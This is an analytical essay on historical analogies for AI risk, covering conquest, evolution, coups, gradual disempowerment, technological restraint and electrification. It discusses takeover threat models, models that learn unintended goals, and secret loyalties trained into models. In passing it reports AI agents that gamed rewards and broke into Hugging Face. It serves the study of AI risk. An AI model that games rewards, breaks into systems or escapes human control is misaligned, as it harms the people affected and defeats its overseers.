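Matthew Barnett objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, had destroyed the American empires. He therefore thought the lesson for AI was about pandemics, which an AI system might engineer, and had little to do with clever minorities. Medical writers still give disease this role. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, for example, calls smallpox the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory.

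Kokotajlo had two replies. Disease did not help Afonso, and even a terrible epidemic would change the odds less than it seems. Suppose a small force appears to have conquered a region 10,000 times its size, but disease had first destroyed a share *d* of the region's strength. The force really overcame odds of

10,000 × (1 − *d*) to 1

If *d* is 90 percent, the odds were still 1,000 to 1, which Kokotajlo considers almost as alarming. For a time he accepted that his conclusion should apply only to periods of chaos and disruption, though he pointed out that such periods are common. He later withdrew that concession.

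Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its power, because its chain of command collapses, nobody tends the crops, and the survivors can no longer act together. Another reader suggested that Barnett's view implied that the society would lose 99.9 percent or more of its power. On that figure, the formula gives odds of only 10 to 1, and it is not very surprising for a well-armed force to win at those odds.

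Historians' estimates suggest that both men were arguing about the wrong number. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) compares Spanish accounts of the 1520 epidemic with accounts in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and concludes that smallpox killed between a tenth and a half of the population of central Mexico, perhaps near the midpoint. A loss of 30 percent would leave the odds at 7,000 to 1. Declines approaching 90 percent took most of a century and several epidemics. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that 5 to 8 million people died in the first epidemic and another 7 to 17 million in those that began in 1545 and 1576, long after Tenochtitlan fell. It argues that the later epidemics were probably a native haemorrhagic fever, made worse by drought and Spanish mistreatment. These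 totals are uncertain, since estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 range from 4.5 million to 30 million.

Smallpox also killed people on both sides, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had done most to keep his people loyal to Cortés. This supports Kokotajlo. But McCaa's evidence also supports a milder version of Barnett's point about coordination. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spanish out of Tenochtitlan, died of smallpox after only 80 days in power. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to make them obey, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do so before Cortés began winning the towns over one at a time. Cortés wrote to the Spanish king that many local chiefs were dying and that their people wanted him to choose the replacements. So an epidemic could badly damage an alliance that depended on a few leaders, even if most people survived.

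The evidence for Peru is much weaker. Popular accounts say that smallpox killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and that his death started the civil war. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for any smallpox epidemic there before 1558 "thin and contradictory". The civil war helped Pizarro, but its cause is uncertain, so the Peruvian case can't settle the argument about disease.

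### Who conquered Mexico

Native allies are a bigger problem for the ratio of 10,000 to 1 than disease is. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish could not have won without them. The people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, first fought Cortés and then joined him. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a place to retreat to. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 was roughly the same order of magnitude as the one defending it. The battle therefore shows that 1,000 people can end up in charge of an alliance comparable in size to the enemy's army and keep control after it wins, but not that 1,000 people can defeat 200,000.

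This fits Kokotajlo's description of conquest as diplomacy better than it fits his emphasis on small armies. Carballo's account also explains why the allies took the risk. He says that Mesoamerican empires usually let defeated states run their own affairs in return for taxes, so the Tlaxcalans had reason to expect a similar arrangement from the Spanish. But the Spanish were building an empire of direct control, and although the Tlaxcalans negotiated some autonomy for the rest of the century, Spain ruled the country. A government or company that used AI to defeat a rival might make the same mistake, by assuming that the AI was aiming for the same kind of victory as past partners.

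A critic of Kokotajlo's follow-up argued that "conquest" is the wrong word, because most people in the Americas did not come under Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that the important moment is when the last realistic chance to expel the invaders passes, even if the worst effects take another century. For AI, that would mean watching for the point after which people could no longer remove a system from power, which might come well before any obvious takeover.

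Most writers who use the conquests ask how the winners won, but Claire Zabel's *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* asks what the losers should have done. Zabel finds this hard to answer even with centuries of hindsight. The Aztec emperor didn't know who the Spanish were, how many more might come or whom they represented. Killing Cortés might have given the Aztecs more time, or it might have drawn a larger army. Zabel also compares the Māori with Aboriginal Australians. Both suffered terribly under British settlement, but the Māori kept somewhat more land and legal recognition. They had adopted firearms quickly, built strong fortifications and had leaders with whom the British could negotiate, though they also benefited from a change in British opinion about colonisation.

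Zabel suggests that a weaker party should narrow the technological gap, study the stronger party, coordinate well and show that it can inflict harm. The advice to coordinate is less certain than the rest. The same critic of Kokotajlo points out that the Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya, who were divided into many small states, than with the Aztecs and Incas, whose empires an invader could seize from the top. Someone reasoning from the Inca case might therefore want many independent companies and governments to develop AI, while someone reasoning from Tlaxcala would worry that an AI system could play them off against each other.

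### Contraception and the goals of trained machines

The conquistadors wanted gold and power before they sailed, so their history doesn't explain why an AI system would want to take over. Researchers usually cite human evolution for that part of the argument. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves in later generations. It produced people who want sex, sweet food and the respect of others, because those desires helped our ancestors leave surviving descendants in the environment they lived in. But it did not produce people whose main goal is to spread their genes, as the use of contraception shows.

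In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, reproductive success to the score that training improves, and a human being to the finished model. The analogy suggests that a model could score well throughout training and still acquire goals its developers never chose, which would become visible only once it had new options. Hubinger and colleagues used the comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) to explain how this might happen. It is also central to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which gives the example of sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies a taste for sugar without supplying the energy that made the taste useful. The evolutionary case goes further than the Hanoi rat bounty, in which officials paid for the wrong thing, because natural selection never stopped favouring reproduction and still produced creatures with other aims.

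In 2022, Soares added a claim about speed, which he called the "sharp left turn". Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with little change in their genes. If an AI system's abilities grew as suddenly, its good behaviour might not keep up, and safety methods that worked on weaker systems would fail when they mattered most.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes this use of evolution. Evolution shapes what a person knows and wants only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain with certain ways of learning and certain built-in rewards. The brain then learns for itself. For most of human history, nearly everything a person learned died with that person. Once people could pass on much more of their knowledge through culture, abilities accumulated very quickly. Pope argues that AI has no similar gain to make from retaining what it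 learns, because training already adjusts the model itself and keeps the results from one step to the next.

Pope also rejects the comparison between our ancestors and a model in training. Modern people learn to like ice cream by tasting it and finding it rewarding, rather than acquiring the taste in the Stone Age and carrying it into the modern world. In AI terms, this resembles a new training run with different data and the same rewards, and the developer's remedy is to avoid rewarding unwanted behaviour.

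Steven Byrnes replied to this side of the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He argued that humans developed science and technology without an outside teacher, by trying things, keeping what worked and building on it. An AI system that learned this way could tell from the results whether a plan worked, but not whether its developers would approve of it. Its abilities could therefore keep growing without new human feedback, while nothing corrected its goals. Pope had allowed that AI might improve very quickly if it did AI research or looked for its own training data, but he didn't think evolution showed what would happen to its goals.

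Pope's objection defeats the claim that evolution predicts a sudden jump under the training methods he described. It is less effective against the more modest claim that a process can select for one thing and produce an agent that wants another, because humans are an example. How likely this is in AI depends on how training works, and a single case from biology is weak evidence about that. The recent accident at Hugging Face fits Pope's account fairly well, because OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models after they used unintended methods. That points to a mistake in the rewards, which developers can look for. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a model that receives the right rewards and still learns the wrong goals.

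### Coups with obedient machines

Political coups are a closer match than the conquistadors for a seizure of power inside a modern state, and scholars have recorded the failures as well as the successes. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts, about half of which succeeded. That figure is hard to apply to AI because coups have been much rarer in rich, long-established democracies such as the United States, where much of the most advanced AI is built.

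*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) uses this history to argue that AI might remove a protection against coups. A person who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to agree.

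The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him or her. A few people at an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, and those loyalties might survive when an army or a ministry adopted the models. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best systems.

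Chin used the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for sudden loss of control, comparing AI systems to the officers who turned on the government. Davidson and colleagues instead compared them to soldiers who never disobey. The two threat models can call for opposite measures, so researchers who plan for only one danger could make the other worse. Training a model to do whatever its operator says would make a revolt by the model less likely, but it would also rule out the kind of refusal that stopped the plotters in Moscow. A single government project might make a rogue system easier to contain while giving whoever controls the project an excellent opportunity to seize power.

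### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a conqueror or plotter. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people could bargain, strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to act on what people want, and those that keep relying on people will be at a competitive disadvantage.

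The history of voting rights offers some support. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and to many women in February 1918, during a war that required conscription and women's work in munitions factories. Oil states are the usual example of the reverse. A government that can fund itself by selling oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so to bargain with them. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

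The historical argument has a simple logic, but the disagreement over oil weakens it. Norway also gives some reason to think that strong institutions could survive the change if they were in place beforehand. But even the richest oil state needs police, soldiers and administrators, who have interests of their own and can withdraw their support. AI might replace them too, so the experience of oil states could understate the danger.

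Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could protect their interests just by using their own AI systems. Even if every system did what its user asked, each person, company and government would still be under pressure to hand over decisions to keep up with the others. They recommend measuring how much influence people still have over important institutions, limiting how much influence AI systems can accumulate, and strengthening the ways people control governments and markets. Safeguards designed to catch a scheming model or a disloyal general would probably miss this kind of change, because each step could be legal and someone would have chosen it for ordinary reasons, such as saving money.

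## Technologies that were held back or spread slowly

Threat models drawn from arms races and conquests usually assume that someone will build the most powerful AI possible and quickly gain an advantage from it. Many politicians assume the same. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

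Some writers collect cases of technologies that societies delayed or gave up, to show that people could also decline to build dangerous AI. Others study technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change how people worked, and expect AI to take about as long.

### Temptations that people resisted

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that AI safety researchers have spent years trying to design safe superhuman machines, yet dismiss slowing AI down as too ambitious. She argues that societies often slow even valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic incentives can also be weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but by Grace's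 account nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace also doubts that building uncontrollable AI would be in anyone's interest. A machine that destroyed its makers would be worthless to them, so people who understood the danger would have no reason to build it. That argument depends on how sure people are of the danger. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely and expects a rival to go ahead may still see a good reason to race.

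Grace thinks AI could be slowed without a world treaty. Funders could move money to safer research, laboratories could agree in advance on when to stop, and governments could limit the supply of chips. She thinks people are too quick to treat temporary delays as worthless. Three months after her essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training the largest models for at least six months, but the leading developers did not pause.

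In the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts collect historical cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names about a dozen plausible examples, but the group has investigated only three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and "challenge trials", in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

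Geoengineering here means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost about a thousandth as much, by the project's estimates. Scientists and environmental groups have prevented even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but showing that would require experiments.

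Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new nuclear reactors, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and reactors stayed expensive.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators get blame if they approve something that goes wrong but little credit if it goes well, so they have good reason to refuse. Norms can change quickly. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years. A taboo would be even harder to establish for AI, because so many people have already built careers on it.

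The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The United States dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network resembling the internet. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, though historians dispute that example because the Tokugawa government restricted guns without abolishing them.

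Maas argues that people underestimate technological restraint because they remember failed arms control but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked. This is a useful correction to histories that cover only bombs and arms races. But many of the projects Maas lists ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or simple error, so they offer little guidance on persuading people to give up AI because it is dangerous. The list also leaves out the dangerous technologies that people did pursue, so it can't be used to estimate how often people choose restraint.

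Maas is cautious about AI for other reasons. Governments found it easier to drop projects that took many years to produce anything useful and belonged to a single institution. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, and if one company stops, others can continue.

### Six attempts at self-government

Researchers and companies sometimes restrain themselves before a government makes them. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke's 2021 project for the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to learn when this happens. Loke found 20 possible cases by searching the internet, reading and asking colleagues, then spent an hour or two on each and scored them on three criteria: whether private researchers or companies led the effort, whether it addressed harm to outsiders, and whether it concerned a technology. The first and last counted double. Seven cases seemed similar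 enough to AI, but Loke dropped one for lack of information.

The remaining six were the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939–40, the Asilomar conference, and efforts by nanotechnologists, biology journals, synthetic biologists and companies that make DNA to order. Loke judged the first two the most successful and found five conditions that seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- People could see the danger.
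- The government looked likely to step in if they did nothing.
- The field was small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, supported the effort.
- So did some respected scientists.

Four DNA synthesis companies had 80 percent of the market, and large pharmaceutical companies pressed them to check their orders and customers. The US government later published guidance that was weaker than both standards the companies had written. The nanotechnologists had no alarming event to point to, and their effort failed.

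Loke calls the ratings highly subjective and warns against generalising from so few cases, most of them from biology. The study also covers only fields in which someone tried to organise restraint, so the conditions may be common too in fields where nobody tried.

Some of the conditions now apply to AI. The break-in at Hugging Face made one danger easier to see, and only a few companies build the most capable models. But a company can release a model without a journal's approval, and a long pause would cost a company whose whole business is AI far more than checking orders costs a DNA manufacturer.

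### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the usual example of a useful technology that the whole world gave up. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a nonflammable, nontoxic coolant for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioning, and to clean electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this, but many American consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of these sprays in 1978. Spray manufacturers could easily switch to pumps or other gases, but refrigeration was harder to change, and world production of CFCs rose again in the 1980s.

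In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the thinning, and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only around 2 percent of its revenue. It had said it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments strengthened the agreement to a full phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

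Countries could also detect cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

AI shares one of the features that made the CFC phase-out possible, since few companies make advanced chips or the largest models. The other features are harder to find. Refrigerators could keep food just as cold with a different gas, but no safer product offers everything that developers hope to get from superintelligence. Narrower AI systems might supply part of it, such as help with discovering drugs. Scientists can measure ozone and CFCs from a distance, but no one can measure the danger of AI that way. DuPont defended CFCs for more than a decade, but it could stop selling them and remain a large chemical company.

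### Human cloning

Governments and scientists acted against human cloning before anyone had done it, whereas the treaty on CFCs banned something people were already using. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. They had obtained one live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. In January 1998 European governments opened a treaty against human cloning for signature, and many countries passed laws against it.

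Human cloning has been held back without a global ban. The US Congress never passed a national ban because its members disagreed about whether to let scientists clone embryos for research. Talks at the United Nations ran into the same dispute and ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never provided any evidence, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person.

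Companies still clone pets and polo ponies, and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. People have therefore come close to being able to clone a human but have held back, partly out of moral revulsion and partly because so many pregnancies with cloned animals fail or produce sick offspring.

Grace counts human cloning and genetic modification together as a technology that countries barely pursue, although it would make them more competitive. The incentive seems weaker than this implies. A government that cloned a brilliant physicist would have to wait more than twenty years for the clone to grow up, and the clone might not choose physics. A company selling cloning would find few customers, and a doctor who performed it might go to prison. AI developers, by contrast, can expect revenue within months.

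In the related case of gene editing, one person ignored the norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had altered the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived and very few people were harmed, but the first violation of a ban on dangerous AI might do so much harm that it would be too late to enforce the ban afterward.

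### What protesters can take credit for

Public protest has also held back technologies that governments or companies wanted. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement against nuclear testing in Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union. The authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the test site closed in 1991. In 2021 an Indigenous council and Swedish environmental groups objected to a Harvard University plan to test geoengineering equipment over northern Sweden. The project's advisers called off the test flight, which would not have released particles, and Harvard later ended the project.

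These results don't show how much the protests contributed. Suppose a cancellation was 80 percent likely with protest and would have been 50 percent likely without it. The protests then raised the likelihood by 30 percentage points, but nobody can observe the 50 percent. Germany's decision to give up nuclear power illustrates the difficulty. In 2010 the government let the country's reactors run longer, which was expected to earn their owners about €73 billion in extra profit, but it reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Decades of protest had prepared the public for the reversal, which the accident prompted.

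People who judge protest by its famous campaigns could also underrate it. A campaign that quickly stops a project leaves little to remember, while one that fails may continue for years and become well known.

### Whether anyone gave up something like AI

The cases differ in how much people gave up and who would have benefited. The estimates for the first three technologies below come from AI Impacts.

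| Technology | Value of going ahead | Who would have gained | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | The world in general | A scientific taboo and campaigners |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Power companies and the public | Regulation, local opposition and accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Mostly the public | Ethics boards |
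| CFCs | A small share of the largest producer's revenue | Chemical companies and their customers | A treaty, substitutes and visible damage |
| Human cloning | Unknown, and mostly decades away | Some parents, perhaps some states | Laws, moral revulsion and failed pregnancies |

The estimated total value of geoengineering and challenge trials is large even compared with funding for AI, which was about $100 billion a year when AI Impacts made the comparison in 2023. But nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate, and vaccine makers would have kept little of an earlier vaccine's value to the public. AI Impacts calls this difficulty in capturing the value the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. The temptation anyone actually resisted may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

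AI offers companies revenue they can keep and governments military power. The closest precedents for giving up that kind of military power are the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. But many of the states that abandoned them could rely on an ally's protection or faced pressure from a stronger power, and the leading powers kept their nuclear weapons. In none of these cases did several rivals give up a technology that each could soon profit from and that each thought might decide a conflict.

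Restraint is still possible, because the belief that AI is extremely valuable could change, as Grace hopes. But AI Impacts points out that matching the restraint nuclear power has met might not be enough. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so stopping half of them removes about half the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping half the developers would help much less.

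### From steam engines to electric motors

People who doubt that societies will refuse AI may still expect them to have time to adapt to it. Their favourite example is the electrification of factories. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

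Slate's *The Shock of the New* (2007) explains why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts. Owners built factories on several floors around the engine and put certain machines close to it, regardless of the order of the work. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric one but kept this layout, so productivity barely improved.

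The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order the work required, and switch off any not in use. This required new buildings and new ways of organising workers. An owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to tear it down, which helps explain why American electrification took off only in the 1920s.

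The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people should expect AI to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, over decades and under human control. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

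Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts summary that they reviewed in draft, gives some of their examples. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers had to learn from real roads. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

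Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and using it a lot. An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people were about a quarter more productive while using it.

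*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research by Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions shifted power towards the countries that spread a technology through their whole economies, regardless of which country pioneered it. If he is right, the AI race matters less than Trump suggested.

### Adoption by late 2026

Critics reply that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these users were mostly trying it out of curiosity, and that a year later the number had only doubled. Growth has since been much stronger. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

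The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much it has changed work. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it every day. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) notes that earlier general-purpose technologies often spread gradually inside firms that had already adopted them. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November 2026, described the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

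A better objection is that companies can test new ways of working with AI agents more easily than factories could with electric motors. A factory owner had to put up a new building to find out whether electric motors would pay, but a company can try a new way of working with AI agents in an afternoon and drop it the next day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, suggests that new methods may therefore spread faster than in earlier transitions, although organisations are still working out the larger changes. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might also do some of the reorganising itself, by learning on the job and solving some of the problems that delay its own use.

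A contributor to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that even the Industrial Revolution was a big enough change to compare with AI. When machines replaced muscles, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains too.

AI capabilities have also advanced quickly, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard this progress as evidence against their view, because they predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept improving rapidly. That is consistent, but it means no benchmark result can test their main claim. Rapid changes in how whole industries work would be much better evidence against it, and the figures on daily use don't yet show such changes.

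They say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, would make them more likely to be wrong. The guide argued in 2025 that researchers were nowhere near this, and that it would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory anyway. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that people should take the possibility seriously, but argued that the framework holds unless some such discontinuity occurs.

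### Pausing or adapting

The two readings of history lead to policies that partly conflict. People who emphasise restraint favour pauses, limits on chips, treaties and strong norms against reckless development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help people adopt AI well and to strengthen the institutions that cope with shocks. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recommends protecting a free press and fair labour markets, and investing in AI literacy and worker training. He opposes "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, arguing that it would concentrate power and make any eventual shock more sudden.

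A policy of restraint does little to address harms from AI that people already use. A pause on training larger models would not stop an employer from misusing today's models, or a society from slowly coming to depend on them. Such a policy also needs a way to deal with developers who continue in secret, as Soviet biologists did after their government had renounced biological weapons.

The weak point in the view of AI as normal technology is its assumption, stated in the guide, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security would have prevented the attack. Even so, slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the model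 could do damage before any customer had adopted it. A small group planning a coup with its own private AI systems would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI either.

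## Whether a case from another field is evidence about AI

People who take electricity as their model for AI and people who take the atomic bomb expect very different things. Both histories are broadly accurate, so the two groups have to settle their disagreement by deciding what they can infer about AI from either case, not by learning more about factories or bombs.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

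Matthew Barnett, who objected to Krakovna's use of COVID-19 and to Kokotajlo's use of the conquistadors, thinks people treat many of the analogies in this debate as a substitute for evidence that nobody has. In 2024 he collected examples from well-known writers, who had compared AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, and a spirit that programmers summon without knowing what will arrive. He argued that these comparisons are not based on a tested model of how AI behaves, but they give people a detailed picture of AI that they then reason from.

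One of Barnett's examples was a comparison that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated, between training an AI system and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be sweet when young and still maul its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a careful upbringing can fail. But people also raise dogs, usually with good results, and the comparison doesn't explain why AI should turn out more like the chimpanzee.

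Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the argument. The book's chapter on why AI would acquire alien motives contains an 800-word conversation between imaginary creatures and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company but, by their reckoning, effectively no experiments. Like Pope, they reject the book's main analogy, between training and natural selection, and think human learning is a closer match. For example, a child who grows up among people who condemn lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

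Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions about existing systems, so that observations could count against it. Some who share Yudkowsky's fears reply that this demand applies to both sides. If two theories predict that AI will behave well until it can resist control, and differ only about what happens afterwards, the good behaviour of today's chatbots isn't evidence for one over the other. The break-in at Hugging Face, eight months after the essay, gave both sides an actual AI incident to argue about, which is better evidence than an analogy. Barnett and colleagues had named the gaming of rewards as a plausible risk, and the agents were trying to game a score. But the attack went well beyond the cheating on coding tasks that the essay had discussed.

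### Analogies that nobody announces

Barnett's critics replied that people reason from known cases whether or not they admit it. Barnett expected AI to join society gradually, with people inspecting and regulating it more as its effects grew, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader pointed out that this forecast had no tested model behind it either and rested on the same kind of informal judgement as an analogy. The 2025 essay supports this reader, because in it Barnett and colleagues argue from historical cases. They expect developers to make AI safe by trial and error because engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer that way.

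Regulators routinely make similar comparisons. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how they extended existing rules on product safety, data protection and online platforms to AI, so the law treats AI sometimes as a tool, sometimes as infrastructure and sometimes as an intermediary. If researchers stopped discussing analogies, the ones built into the law would remain in force, and fewer people would examine them.

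Analogies are hard to avoid, but a habit can be common and still often mislead people. According to FPRI (2016), an American foreign-policy think tank, analogies are the most prominent and most troubled way policy-makers use history. One of its examples is the first Bush administration's approach to the Gulf War of 1990–91, when comparisons with Munich and Vietnam were everywhere. People usually cite Munich to urge firmness against an aggressor and Vietnam to warn of a long war, so an official could find a precedent for either instinct.

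Barnett himself accepts analogies used only to explain an idea. He also allows that past cases can support an estimate of how often something happens, if the researcher looks for every relevant example and not just those that suit the argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more favourable, and treats historical comparison, modelling and simulation as legitimate evidence for policy on harms that haven't happened yet. But it refers to the kind of rigorous comparison that economists and public health researchers use to find lessons that hold across many cases. Few comparisons in AI safety writing meet that standard.

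### Which uses count as evidence

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy as a source of concepts, warnings and precedents for bold proposals. We can test which of these uses are evidence by supposing historians discovered that the episode never happened. A conclusion that relied on the episode as evidence would lose support, but an idea that the episode had only suggested would be as good as before.

A concept drawn from a historical case can hold even if the case never happened. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races. In this model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result follows from the model's assumptions and would hold even if there had never been an arms race. Nuclear history helped the researchers think of it, but finding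 out whether it is true of AI requires checking whether AI companies behave as the model assumes.

A warning drawn from a historical case depends on the case having happened. If Baruch had never made his offer, researchers would have much less reason to think that rivals will reject an AI agreement that seems to lock in one country's lead. The Baruch Plan is therefore evidence for the warning, but only moderate evidence, because the plan had several other weaknesses.

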